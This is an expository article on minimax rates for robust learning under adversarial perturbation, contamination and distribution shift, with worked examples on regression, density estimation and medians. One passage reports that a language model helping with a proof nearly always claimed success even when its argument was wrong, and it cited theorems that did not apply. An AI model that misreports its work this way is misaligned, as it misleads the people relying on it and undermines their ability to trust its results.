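# How much worst-case perturbation costs a learner: minimax rates for robust empirical risk minimisation under distribution shift

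## Excess risk, perturbation budgets and minimax rates

Statistical learning theory studies predictors that are fitted to a finite set of examples and then applied to new cases. Its classical results assume that the examples and the new cases come from the same distribution. This assumption often fails because a sensor drifts, a hospital buys a different scanner, or someone slips false records into a training set or puts a sticker on a traffic sign. Minimax theory measures the harm. The theorist sets a budget for the disturbance, assumes the worst disturbance within it, and asks how small the best possible learner can keep its error. The answer is usually a formula in the number of training examples, $n$, and the size of the budget.

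Xu, Bello and Honorio (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Adversarial Learning*, credit Abraham Wald with proposing in 1939 that statisticians choose the procedure whose largest risk is smallest. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) traces the concern that an assumed distribution may be wrong to robust statistics and to Peter Huber's work on contaminated samples in the 1960s. According to Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, attacks on the inputs of a trained predictor became a large research field only after studies of image classifiers from 2013 onwards. Those studies showed that an accurate neural network can misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to notice.

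### Risk, ERM and robust ERM

Suppose that an engineer wants to know the temperature $Y$ inside a furnace and can only read a voltage $X$ from a sensor on its wall. A predictor $f$ turns the voltage into a temperature, and a loss $\ell$, for instance the squared difference $(f(X)-Y)^2$, scores the result. The risk of $f$ is its expected loss on data from a stated distribution:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

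The engineer does not know the distribution and so cannot compute $R(f)$. What the engineer has is $n$ past pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ of voltage and temperature. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) puts the average loss on those pairs in the place of the risk. Out of a hypothesis class $\mathcal F$, say all straight lines, it selects

$$\hat f_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

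Now let the sensor in service misread by up to $r$. The quantity of interest becomes the worst-case risk, and robust ERM minimises its average over the training examples:

$$R_r(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-X\|\le r}\ell(f(x'),Y)\Big],\qquad \hat f_{\mathrm{rob}} = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le r}\ell(f(x'),y_i).$$

In classification the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so $R_r(f)$ is the probability that at least one point within $r$ of the input receives the wrong label.

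Two training examples show how ERM and robust ERM differ. Both have the reading $x=1$, and their true values are $y=1$ and $y=3$. Let the class contain the lines $f(x)=ax$. ERM gives the slope $a=2$, with an average squared loss of 1. If each reading may be off by up to $r=0.5$, in whichever direction increases the loss more, the worst-case loss on an example $(x,y)$ is $(|ax-y|+|a|r)^2$, which averages 4 at slope 2. Robust ERM gives the slope 1.2. This lowers the average worst-case loss to 3.2, because a flatter line is less sensitive to errors in the reading, but raises the ordinary loss from 1 to 1.64.

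Moving inputs is only one kind of disturbance. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, write a more general objective. Let $P_n$ be the empirical distribution, which gives each training example the weight $1/n$, and let $\mathcal U$ be an ambiguity set, a collection of distributions $Q$ close to $P_n$. The learner then selects

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

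This is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). If $\mathcal U$ contains only $P_n$, the formula reduces to ERM. Adversarial training, which means training a neural network on inputs altered to raise its loss, approximates robust ERM.

Excess risk is the risk of a predictor minus one of two benchmarks for the best attainable performance. The ordinary benchmark $R^*=\inf_f R(f)$ is the lowest risk attainable without perturbation. For the furnace with squared loss, it is the variation in temperature that the voltage leaves unexplained. The robust benchmark $R_r^*=\inf_f R_r(f)$ is the lowest worst-case risk attainable under perturbation.

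### Where a perturbation can enter

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) describes three steps between the clean distribution and the test distribution. Contamination turns the clean distribution into the one that generates the training data, sampling draws $n$ examples from it, and a further shift separates those examples from the test distribution. A predictor can therefore do badly because the training data were corrupt, because there were too few examples, or because the distribution changed afterwards. Another possible cause, outside this sequence, is an attack on individual test inputs, in which the population of inputs stays the same but someone alters each input before it reaches the predictor.

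Training data can be corrupted in a weaker or a stronger form. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes the weaker form as one in which the examples are independent draws from a contaminated distribution. In the stronger form, the adversary sees the clean sample before deciding what to alter. In either case, the adversary need not be a person and could be, for example, a scanner with the wrong settings.

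The remedy depends on where the perturbation enters. Minimising the worst-case risk over nearby distributions, as in DRO, is a natural precaution against a future shift. When the training data are already corrupted, the learner needs something closer to the opposite, because the aim is to recover the clean distribution. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that the optimistic version of the problem, which takes the best distribution in the ambiguity set instead of the worst, recovers many estimators from robust statistics.

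### The budgets

Five budgets cover the cases in which the cost of a perturbation has a known or partly known rate.

| Budget | Point of entry | What it limits | Disturbance it models |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | single test inputs | the distance by which each input may move | misread voltages, altered pixels, stickers on traffic signs |
| $w$ | training data or test distribution | the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other | a badly calibrated sensor, a change of imaging equipment |
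| $\kappa$ | training data | the fraction of examples that an adversary may replace with anything at all | outliers, typing errors, planted records |
| $\rho$ | test distribution | the divergence between the test and the training distribution, so that examples may change in weight | a different mix of customers, patients or regions |
| $B$ | test distribution | the ratio of the test density to the training density at any input | inputs that turn up more often in use than in training, with the same relation between input and answer |

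*Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (Chao and Dobriban, 2023) focuses on the contrast between $w$ and $\kappa$. For a clean observation $X$ and its perturbed version $X'$, the Wasserstein budget requires $\mathbb{E}\,\|X-X'\|\le w$, while the contamination budget requires $\mathbb{P}(X\ne X')\le\kappa$. (A common variant of the Wasserstein distance averages squared distances and then takes the root.) Either budget can be small while the other is large. Chao and Dobriban give the example of tissue images from several hospitals, where differences in imaging technique shift every image slightly without creating outliers. Similarly, a sensor that always reads 0.1 too high has $w=0.1$, but $\kappa=1$ because every reading is wrong. If instead one record in a thousand is off by a million, then $\kappa=0.001$ and $w=1000$.

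The radius $r$ caps how far each input can move, while the budget $w$ caps only the average movement, so an adversary with budget $w$ can leave most points alone and move a few of them far. However, an attack of radius $r$ can also be described as a ball of test distributions in a suitable Wasserstein distance.

The budgets $\rho$ and $B$ limit changes in how often examples occur, not changes to the examples themselves. Suppose that 90% of the furnace readings in training come from the day shift and 10% from the night shift, and that in use the two are equally common. Night readings are then five times as frequent as in training, so the density ratio reaches $B=5$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard choice for measuring $\rho$, is the average of the logarithm of that ratio under the test distribution, and here it equals $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)\approx0.51$. Both measures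 become infinite if the test distribution contains inputs that never occur in training, whereas a Wasserstein ball allows such inputs. A divergence ball of radius $\rho$ around the distribution of whole examples lets the relation between voltage and temperature change, because it can give more weight to the hot readings at a given voltage. The usual assumption with $B$ is that this relation stays fixed.

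With no perturbation, $r$, $w$, $\kappa$ and $\rho$ are all 0 and $B$ is 1.

### Minimax risk and the two-point argument

Let $\mathcal P$ be a class of problems, for example all distributions whose regression function has a bounded slope. The minimax risk is

$$\inf_{\hat f}\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal P,\ \text{perturbation}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\text{excess risk of }\hat f\,],$$

where the supremum runs over the problems and all perturbations within the budget, and the infimum over every learner, however slow or strange. It is the worst-case risk of the learner for which that worst case is smallest. The minimax rate is the order of this quantity in $n$ and the budget, without its constant factors. Rigollet and Hütter (2023), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, explain the convention by remarking that one may as well write $\sigma^2d/n$ as $7\sigma^2d/n$.

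Establishing a minimax rate takes two proofs. The upper bound requires a method whose risk is at most a constant times the rate. The lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every possible method. The simplest way to prove one is Le Cam's two-point argument.

Suppose the engineer aims the sensor at a constant quantity $\theta$ and takes $n$ independent readings, each normal with mean $\theta$ and variance 1. The average of the readings has an expected squared error of $1/n$. Could another estimate have a worst-case error of a smaller order?

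We start with an easier problem in which the engineer knows that $\theta$ is either 0 or $\delta=1/\sqrt n$. The worst case over these two values cannot exceed the worst case over all values, so any lower bound for the easier problem also holds for the original one.

The engineer can turn an estimate $\hat\theta$ into a decision by choosing whichever of 0 and $\delta$ is nearer to it. If the choice is wrong, $\hat\theta$ is at least $\delta/2$ from the true value, so the squared error is at least $\delta^2/4$. The expected squared error is therefore at least $\delta^2/4$ times the probability of a wrong choice.

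That probability has a floor. The total variation distance between two distributions $P_0$ and $P_1$, written $\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, every decision rule satisfies

$$P_0(\text{declare }\delta)+P_1(\text{declare }0)\ \ge\ 1-\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1),$$

with equality for the rule that picks the candidate under which the data are more probable. The larger of the two error probabilities is then at least $\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})$.

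Only the value of TV is missing. Everything that the $n$ readings reveal about $\theta$ is in their average, which has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, so the two candidates lie one standard deviation apart. For two normal distributions of variance 1 whose means differ by $g$, the total variation distance is $2\Phi(g/2)-1$, with $\Phi$ the standard normal distribution function; *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (2026) gives the short derivation. At $g=1$ this is 0.38. The best possible test errs about 31% of the time, and it does so whether $n$ is ten or ten million, because the candidates draw closer together exactly as fast as the average sharpens. Put the pieces together:

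$$\text{minimax risk}\ \ge\ \frac{\delta^2}{4}\times0.31\ \approx\ \frac{0.077}{n}.$$

The sample average attains $1/n$, so the rate is $1/n$ and no method can improve on it by more than a constant.

The gap $1/\sqrt n$ is a compromise. Candidates much closer together are harder to tell apart, but confusing them adds little error. At a gap of $10/\sqrt n$, the test almost never errs, so the bound is too small to be useful. The best gap is about $2.4/\sqrt n$, which raises the constant to 0.17, but the bound is still a constant factor below $1/n$. *Statistical decision theory in thermodynamics* (2026) compares Le Cam's bound, which covers all estimators, with the Cramér–Rao inequality, which gives $1/n$ but in its usual form covers only unbiased estimators.

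Exact formulas for total variation are rare. Balakrishnan and Tong (2020) point out in their lecture notes, *Advanced Statistical Theory I*, that total variation does not decompose over independent samples, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence adds, so $n$ samples have $n$ times the divergence of one. For the two sensor hypotheses, this divergence is $n\delta^2/2=1/2$. Rigollet and Hütter prove a version of Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, which limits TV to 0.71 here and leaves an error probability of at least 15%. The resulting bound has a worse constant but the same rate.

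The two-point bound is too weak when $\theta$ has many coordinates. The average of $n$ readings in $d$ dimensions has expected squared error $\sigma^2d/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance in each coordinate, but the two-point bound does not depend on $d$, because a learner who knows the two candidates can ignore every direction except the line between them. The usual solution is to use $M$ candidates spread through the space. By Fano's inequality, the probability of picking the wrong one is at least $1-(\overline{\mathrm{KL}}+\log2)/\log M$, where $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence between pairs. Since $M$ can be exponential in $d$, $\log M$ can grow linearly with $d$, which restores the factor $d$ in the bound.

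A perturbation fits into the two-point argument without further machinery. Let an adversary add the same constant, of size at most $w$, to all the training readings. If $\theta=-w$ the adversary adds $w$, and if $\theta=w$ the adversary subtracts it. Either way the readings scatter around 0. The two data distributions now coincide, TV is zero, and more readings are of no use. An estimate $\hat\theta$ has squared errors $(\hat\theta+w)^2$ and $(\hat\theta-w)^2$ in the two cases, and their average, $\hat\theta^2+w^2$, never drops below $w^2$. (The largest gap between parameters that a perturbation can hide in this way has a name, the modulus of continuity.)

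For this constant shift Chao and Dobriban find the minimax risk exactly. It is

$$w^2+\frac{d\sigma^2}{n},$$

and the plain sample average attains it. Here $d\sigma^2/n$ is the statistical term, which is due to having only $n$ examples and remains when the budget is zero, and $w^2$ is the perturbation term. The two are equal at the critical budget $w=\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$. With one coordinate, unit noise and 10,000 readings, the critical budget is 0.01: a calibration error of a hundredth of the noise does as much harm as all the noise that survives the averaging. Beyond that point the engineer gains more by recalibrating the sensor than by collecting readings.

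### Hölder smoothness and VC dimension

Rates depend on how rich the class of problems is. For functions with numerical values the usual measure is Hölder smoothness, a number $\beta>0$. When $\beta\le1$, a function is $\beta$-smooth if

$$|f(x)-f(z)|\le L\,\|x-z\|^{\beta}\quad\text{for all }x,z,$$

with some constant $L$. At $\beta=1$ this bounds the slope, and one calls the function Lipschitz. A calibration curve that never rises or falls by more than two degrees per millivolt is an example, kinks included. The square root on $[0,1]$ is infinitely steep at zero and has only $\beta=1/2$. Above 1 the condition applies to derivatives: a function with $\beta=2$ has a derivative, and that derivative is itself Lipschitz. In the form that Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, use, the class also bounds the function and its derivatives.

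The two-point argument shows how the achievable error depends on smoothness. Balakrishnan and Tong consider estimating an $L$-Lipschitz function at the midpoint of $[0,1]$ from $n$ noisy values at random points. One candidate is the zero function, and the other is zero except for a tent of half-width $h$ and height $Lh$ centred at the midpoint. Only the roughly $2hn$ observations under the tent help distinguish the two, and the signal in each is at most $Lh$. The divergence between the two data sets is $nL^2h^3/3$. Holding it constant makes $h$ of order $n^{-1/3}$, so the tent's height, which is the error the learner risks at the midpoint, is of the same order. For general smoothness $\beta$ in $d$ dimensions, the same construction gives an error of order $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, or the square of that under squared loss.

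At these rates, halving the estimation error takes 4 times the data for a single mean, 8 times for a Lipschitz function of one variable, about 5.7 times for a function of one variable with $\beta=2$, and 4,096 times for a Lipschitz function of ten variables.

The VC dimension $v$, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures the richness of a class of two-label classifiers without reference to distance. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "sound the alarm if the reading exceeds $t$", one for each threshold $t$, have $v=1$. They can give a single reading either label, but no threshold sounds the alarm for the lower of two different readings and not for the higher. Rules that sound the alarm when the reading is inside an interval have $v=2$. They can label any two points in every possible way, but with three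 points they cannot sound the alarm for the outer two and not for the middle one.

The VC dimension limits how many labellings a class can produce. On 100 distinct readings there are $2^{100}$ possible labellings, and the threshold rules produce only 101 of them. In general, a class of VC dimension $v$ produces at most about $(en/v)^v$ labellings of $n\ge v$ points, where $e\approx2.718$, which is a polynomial in $n$. With so few labellings, a rule is unlikely to do well on the training examples by luck alone. Without perturbation, and at any fixed level of confidence, a learner needs on the order of $v/\tau^2$ examples to come within $\tau$ of the best rule in the class, or $v/\tau$ if some rule in the class makes no errors.

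### Why the benchmark matters

The excess of a predictor over the ordinary benchmark splits into two parts, as Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, write it:

$$R_r(f)-R^*=\big[R_r(f)-R_r^*\big]+\big[R_r^*-R^*\big].$$

The first bracket is the excess over the robust benchmark, and a good learner can shrink it with more data. The second contains neither $f$ nor $n$ and measures how much the attack raises the risk for someone who knows the distribution perfectly.

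Suppose the furnace has two equally common states, normal and overheating, whose readings are Gaussian with variance 1 and means $-2$ and $+2$. The best classifier puts its threshold at 0. It errs when noise moves a reading more than 2 units towards the other state's mean, which happens 2.3% of the time, so the ordinary benchmark is 2.3%. An adversary who can shift each reading by $r=1$ pushes it towards the threshold, so noise of more than 1 unit now causes an error, and the error rate rises to 15.9%. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives a formula showing that no other classifier does better against this attack, so 15.9% is the robust benchmark.

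Now suppose the learner must estimate the right cut, and puts it halfway between the averages of the two classes in a training set. With $n=100$ examples, half from each class, the cut is typically off by 0.1. The worst-case error is then 15.99%, which exceeds the robust benchmark by 0.12 percentage points and the ordinary benchmark by 13.7. With 10,000 examples, the excess over the robust benchmark falls to about 0.001 points, but the excess over the ordinary benchmark is still 13.6 points and stays there as the training set grows.

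A threshold that is off by 0.1 adds 0.054 points to the risk without an attack and 0.12 points with one. Both excesses shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so under attack this learner needs about 2.2 times as many examples to come equally close to the best achievable risk, which in that case is the robust benchmark. Dan and colleagues prove that for Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions, the minimax excess over the robust benchmark falls at the rate $d/n$, as long as the difficulty of the attacked problem stays fixed.

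Theorems that look contradictory often differ only in this choice. Zhang and colleagues measure against the ordinary benchmark and find a perturbation term in $r$ that, in the worst case, remains even when the learner knows the distribution. Peng and Yang do much the same for regression. They compare the prediction at the attacked input with the true function's value at the clean one, so even the true function has positive risk unless it is flat. Hanneke and Shaeiri measure against the best worst-case risk within a hypothesis class of finite VC dimension. They prove that attacks increase the number of examples a learner needs, in the worst case over distributions, by at most a constant factor. Ordinary learning already requires that many examples for some distributions. An attack may still raise the number needed for a particular distribution, and Hanneke and Shaeiri cite earlier work that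 showed such an increase.

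## Linear regression and density estimation from corrupted training data

An adversary who sees the training data before corrupting it can do more than shift every value by the same constant. It can move each value by a different amount and coordinate the moves. Chao and Dobriban work out exactly how much harm this does in linear regression when a Wasserstein budget limits the adversary.

### Least squares under small shifts

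The learner has $n$ uncorrupted inputs with $d$ coordinates each, which form the rows of a matrix $X$. The true responses $Y$ equal $X\theta$ plus noise that has variance $\sigma^2$ and is uncorrelated across responses. The learner sees altered responses $Y'$. The adversary must keep $W_2(Y,Y')\le\sqrt n\,w$, where $W_2$ is the 2-Wasserstein distance, so the root-mean-square change per response is at most $w$.

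The loss is the prediction error $\|X(\hat\theta-\theta)\|^2/n$, the average squared gap between the predicted and the true mean responses at the $n$ inputs. This is an excess over the ordinary benchmark, because even someone who knew $\theta$ could not predict the noise in new responses. Its minimax value is

$$\Big(w+\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac dn}\Big)^2,$$

and least squares, which is ERM with squared loss, attains it at every $w$. The learner does not need to know the budget or even suspect an adversary.

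The upper bound holds because least squares projects the response vector onto the $d$-dimensional space of vectors of the form $X\theta$, and a projection never lengthens a vector. If the adversary changes the responses by $w$ in root mean square, the fitted values therefore change by at most $w$. On clean data the fitted values have error $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$, so by the triangle inequality the total error is at most $\sigma\sqrt{d/n} + w$.

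The lower bound comes from an attack that makes this inequality an equality. Write $P$ for the projection. The adversary, who knows $\theta$, computes the error $PY-X\theta$ that least squares is about to make, and pushes the data further along it:

$$Y'=Y+\zeta\,(PY-X\theta),\qquad \zeta=\frac{w}{\sigma\sqrt{d/n}}.$$

The error in the fitted values is now $1+\zeta$ times the original. If the noise is Gaussian, even a learner who knows how the data were altered cannot undo the change, because the altered data have exactly the distribution of uncorrupted data whose noise is $1+\zeta$ times as large in the $d$ directions that the model can fit. On such data no method has a worst-case risk below $(1+\zeta)^2\sigma^2d/n$, which is the formula above in another form. Chao and Dobriban make the argument rigorous with a sequence of prior distributions that spread $\theta$ over an ever larger region.

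The exact result concerns predictions at the training inputs. The error in the coefficients can be larger, since the perturbation can add as much as $\sqrt n\,w/\sigma_{\min}(X)$ to it, where $\sigma_{\min}(X)$ is the smallest singular value of the input matrix. If two sensors record nearly the same thing, this singular value is small, and a tiny change in the responses can shift a large weight from one sensor to the other. With $\sigma_{\min}(X)=0.1\sqrt n$, a budget of $w$ can move the coefficients by $10w$. Least squares still has the best possible rate, and its squared error is within a factor of four of the minimax risk.

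### Coordinated, independent and constant shifts

Estimating a mean in $d$ dimensions shows how much the adversary gains by coordination. Chao and Dobriban compare three adversaries with the same budget. The first adds the same vector to every observation, regardless of the sample. The second perturbs each observation without regard to the others. The third, which is the most powerful, sees the whole sample. The following table uses $\sigma=1$, $d=10$, $n=1000$ and $w=0.05$, for which the risk on clean data is 0.01.

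| Shift | Minimax risk | Value |
|---|---|---|
| constant | $w^2+\dfrac{d\sigma^2}{n}$ | 0.0125 |
| independent, if $w>\sigma\sqrt d/(n-1)$ | $w^2+\dfrac{d\sigma^2}{n-1}$ | 0.0125 |
| coordinated | $\big(w+\sigma\sqrt{d/n}\big)^2$ | 0.0225 |

The sample mean is exactly minimax in all three cases. The coordinated attack is the same as in regression. The adversary sees in which direction the sample mean has missed $\theta$ by chance and moves every observation a little further that way. Here $\zeta=0.5$, so the attack increases the sample mean's error by half and multiplies the risk by 2.25.

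An adversary who must perturb each observation independently cannot know in which direction the average will miss $\theta$, so it has two options. Take $\sigma=d=1$. Stretching each observation away from $\theta$ by a factor of $1+w$ increases the variance of the average and gives a risk of $(1+w)^2/n$. Shifting every observation the same way creates a bias and gives a risk of $w^2+1/n$. Stretching increases the risk more only when $w$ is below about $1/n$. In the ten-dimensional example the switch comes at $w\approx0.003$, so at $w=0.05$ the independent adversary does almost the same as the constant adversary.

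The three risks are never more than a factor of two apart, so they have the same rate and the same critical budget, $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$, which is 0.1 here. But they behave differently well below that budget. At $w=0.01$, a constant shift raises the risk by 1% and a coordinated shift raises it by 21%. The difference comes from the cross term $2w\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$, which exists only when the perturbation can line up with the sampling error.

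The classical estimator is not always optimal, even under Wasserstein shifts. Suppose the readings are uniform on an interval of length 1 and the engineer wants its midpoint. On clean data the best estimate is halfway between the smallest and largest readings, with a typical error of order $1/n$, whereas the sample mean has an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. But the first estimate depends on only two readings, and a coordinated adversary can use the whole budget on the smallest one. Any given reading is the smallest with probability $1/n$, so a budget of $w$ per reading allows a move of $w\sqrt n$. With $n=1000$ and $w=0.001$, this lowers the smallest reading by 0.032 and the estimate by 0.016. The sample mean is then the better choice, with a worst-case error of about 0.010. Chao and Dobriban recommend switching to the sample mean once $w$ exceeds the order of $1/n$. In the 2023 version of their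 paper, the upper and lower bounds for this problem do not match when $w$ is between $n^{-3/2}$ and $n^{-1/2}$.

### Estimating a density

A mean uses all the data equally. A density at a single point $x_0$ depends on the few observations nearby, so an adversary can concentrate on those. Let the sample come from a density $\tilde f$ instead of the true density $f$. Both are $\beta$-smooth in $d$ dimensions, and the distance between them is at most $w$ in the Wasserstein distance of order $s$, which limits $(\mathbb E\|X-X'\|^s)^{1/s}$. The larger $s$ is, the more a long move costs. The minimax squared error for $f(x_0)$ then has the rate

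$$\max\Big\{n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}},\ \ w^{\frac{2\beta}{\beta+1+d/s}}\Big\}.$$

*Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (Dobriban, 2025) describes how this result came about. The proof is in the third version of the preprint by Chao and Dobriban.

The method that attains the rate is ordinary kernel density estimation, which takes a weighted count of the sample points within a bandwidth $h$ of $x_0$ and divides by the volume. It makes three errors. Averaging over a neighbourhood blurs the density, which costs $h^\beta$. The count is random, which costs $1/\sqrt{nh^d}$. The third error comes from the adversary. Only a fraction $h^d$ of the points lie near $x_0$, so the adversary can spend the whole budget on them and move each by $wh^{-d/s}$. The weights of the kernel have a slope of order $h^{-(d+1)}$, so the estimate changes by

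$$h^{d}\cdot wh^{-d/s}\cdot h^{-(d+1)}=w\,h^{-(1+d/s)}.$$

Setting this equal to $h^\beta$ gives the bandwidth $h=w^{1/(\beta+1+d/s)}$ and the perturbation term of the rate. When the budget is large, the learner should smooth more than it would with the same number of clean samples.

A two-point argument shows that no other method avoids this error. One candidate density is flat near $x_0$ and the other has a bump there, of width $h$ and height $h^\beta$. The adversary can flatten the bump by moving every point in the neighbourhood a distance of order $h^{\beta+1}$, rather than carrying the surplus mass across the bump's whole width. Since a fraction $h^d$ of the mass moves, this shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of $h^{\beta+1+d/s}$. With a budget of that size the adversary can hide an error of $h^\beta$, which matches the upper bound.

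The critical budget is

$$w=n^{-\frac{\beta+1+d/s}{2\beta+d}}.$$

For a density of one variable with $\beta=2$ and $s=2$, the critical budget is $n^{-0.7}$, or about 0.0016 with 10,000 observations, compared with 0.01 for a mean with unit noise. Better instruments also improve density estimates less. Above the critical budget, making $w$ ten times smaller divides the squared error of the mean by 100, but that of the density by only about 14, because the density's perturbation term is $w^{8/7}$. In ten dimensions that term is $w^{1/2}$, and the same improvement divides the squared error by about 3.

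The 2023 version of the work did not settle this rate. In the one-dimensional case with $\beta=2$ and $s=2$, the lower bound was of order $w^{8/5}$ and the upper bound of order $w$. Neither was tight, and Chao and Dobriban did not know which to improve. From October 2025, Dobriban worked on the problem with GPT-5 Pro, a language model from OpenAI. For the upper bound, the model suggested integrating the kernel's slope along the straight path from each point to its new position. For the lower bound, it suggested the Benamou–Brenier formula, which computes transport distances from a continuous flow of mass and shows that flattening a bump takes little transport. Dobriban had not known this technique and estimates that the model saved several months of work.

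The model also made mistakes, such as citing textbook theorems that covered only Euclidean distance when the proof needed other distances. It cited one of these theorems for the claim that the density of the points stays bounded while they move. Proving that claim for the other distances was the hardest step, and Dobriban eventually sketched a proof and had the model complete it. The model nearly always reported success, whether or not its argument was correct, and when Dobriban pointed out an error, it often produced a longer argument with a new error. The project took a few weeks and hundreds of queries.

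### Replaced examples and the modulus of continuity

The adversary now replaces only a fraction $\kappa$ of the examples. In Huber's model, the weaker form of this corruption, examples are drawn independently from the mixture $(1-\kappa)P+\kappa Q$, where $P$ is the clean distribution and $Q$ is arbitrary. The strong adversary sees the clean sample before replacing up to $\kappa n$ examples.

The tool for lower bounds is the modulus of continuity, the largest difference in a parameter between two distributions that the budget allows the adversary to confuse. For Huber's model it is

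$$m(\kappa)=\sup\Big\{|\theta(P_1)-\theta(P_2)|\ :\ \mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2)\le\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}\Big\}.$$

The condition on the total variation distance lets the adversary make $P_1$ and $P_2$ indistinguishable. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be their densities. If $P_1$ is the truth, the adversary adds just enough outliers where $p_2$ is larger than $p_1$ to fill the gap. If $P_2$ is the truth, the adversary does the reverse. In both cases the observed data have the density $(1-\kappa)\max(p_1,p_2)$, which integrates to $(1-\kappa)(1+\mathrm{TV})$, and this is exactly 1 when $\mathrm{TV}=\kappa/(1-\kappa)$. Since the learner sees the same distribution either way, even a larger sample cannot show which candidate is true, and any estimate misses one of the two parameters by at least $m(\kappa)/2$.

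With unit variance and $\kappa=0.05$, two normal distributions whose means differ by 0.132 have a total variation distance of 0.0526, which is $0.05/0.95$. An error of 0.066, half the gap between the means, is therefore unavoidable with any number of readings. The average of $n$ clean readings has a typical error of that size at $n\approx230$, so beyond a few hundred readings, outliers are the main source of error. For small $\kappa$, the total variation distance grows in proportion to the gap between the means, so the unavoidable error is of order $\kappa$ times the standard deviation of the noise.

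### Averages and medians

The modulus also explains why the average is optimal for one kind of corruption and useless for the other. When the adversary moves every reading slightly, the average moves by the mean displacement, which is at most $w$. No method can do better, because a constant shift makes an error of $w$ unavoidable.

An adversary who replaces data points can move them any distance. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) points out that moving a fraction $\kappa$ of the mass over a distance $D$ changes the distribution by $\kappa$ in total variation but by $\kappa D$ in Wasserstein distance. The average also moves by $\kappa D$, so the adversary can shift it arbitrarily far.

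The median, by contrast, resists outliers but is sensitive to changes in readings close to it. It depends on how many readings lie on each side, so an outlier at a million does no more harm than an outlier at three. If 5% of the data are outliers and all lie far to the right, the median of the mixture is the point $m$ with $0.95\,\Phi(m)=0.5$, so $m\approx0.066$, which equals the lower bound. To move the median from 0 to $g$ by shifting readings, the adversary only has to raise those between 0 and $g$ to $g$. The squared Wasserstein distance of this change is about $0.4\,g^3/3$, so an adversary limited to a distance of $w=0.05$ can move the median to $g\approx0.27$.

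| Error with unlimited normal data | every reading may shift, $w=0.05$ | outliers, $\kappa=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| average | 0.05 | unlimited |
| median | 0.27 | 0.066 |
| best possible | 0.05 | 0.066 |

Choosing a learning method therefore requires knowing what kind of corruption to expect. Robustness to outliers does not protect against a miscalibrated sensor and may increase the resulting error.

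### Regression with replaced examples

In linear regression, least squares fails for the same reason as the average. The usual first remedy is median regression, which minimises the sum of absolute rather than squared residuals. It tolerates corrupted responses but not corrupted inputs. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with one input variable. The adversary places all the outliers at a single point with an enormous input $x_0$ and the response $b_0x_0$. A line that misses this point incurs a loss proportional to $\kappa x_0$, which outweighs everything the clean data can contribute, so the adversary can set the fitted slope to any value $b_0$.

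For Gaussian inputs and noise, the best possible error in the coefficients under Huber contamination has the rate

$$\sigma\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac dn}+\kappa\Big).$$

The critical budget is $\kappa=\sqrt{d/n}$. With ten coefficients and 1,000 examples, that is 10% of the data, and with 100,000 examples it is 1%.

One method that attains this rate maximises regression depth. For a candidate coefficient vector and a direction $v$ in input space, it counts the examples whose residual has the same sign as the input's component along $v$. The signs are unrelated if the candidate is correct, so the count is about half the sample in every direction, whereas a wrong candidate has a clearly smaller count in some direction. The depth of a candidate is its smallest count over all directions, and the method selects the deepest candidate. An outlier changes each count by at most one, however extreme it is,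 so the adversary cannot gain from huge inputs. Finding the deepest candidate is infeasible when $d$ is large, but other algorithms come close to this rate in polynomial time.

### When the error can still vanish

An estimator is consistent if its error tends to zero as the sample grows. The term $\sigma\kappa$ rules this out for a fixed $\kappa$, but the two-point construction behind that term uses all the freedom that Huber's model gives the adversary. Diakonikolas and colleagues compare seven ways to contaminate a regression with Gaussian inputs and show which still allow consistency when $\kappa$ is a small constant.

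| What the adversary may do | Consistent estimation |
|---|---|
| replace the noise in a response, without regard to the input | possible |
| replace a response, without regard to the input | possible |
| replace a response with probability $\kappa$, using the input to choose the false value | possible |
| the same, but strike more often at some inputs than at others, with probability $\kappa$ on average | impossible |
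| replace inputs and responses, with a cap on how often any false input may occur | impossible |
| replace inputs and responses freely (Huber) | impossible |
| choose any joint distribution within total variation distance $\kappa$ | impossible |

The boundary runs between the third and the fourth row. In the third case the minimax rate is

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac dn}+\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{\log(n\kappa^2/d+e)}}\right).$$

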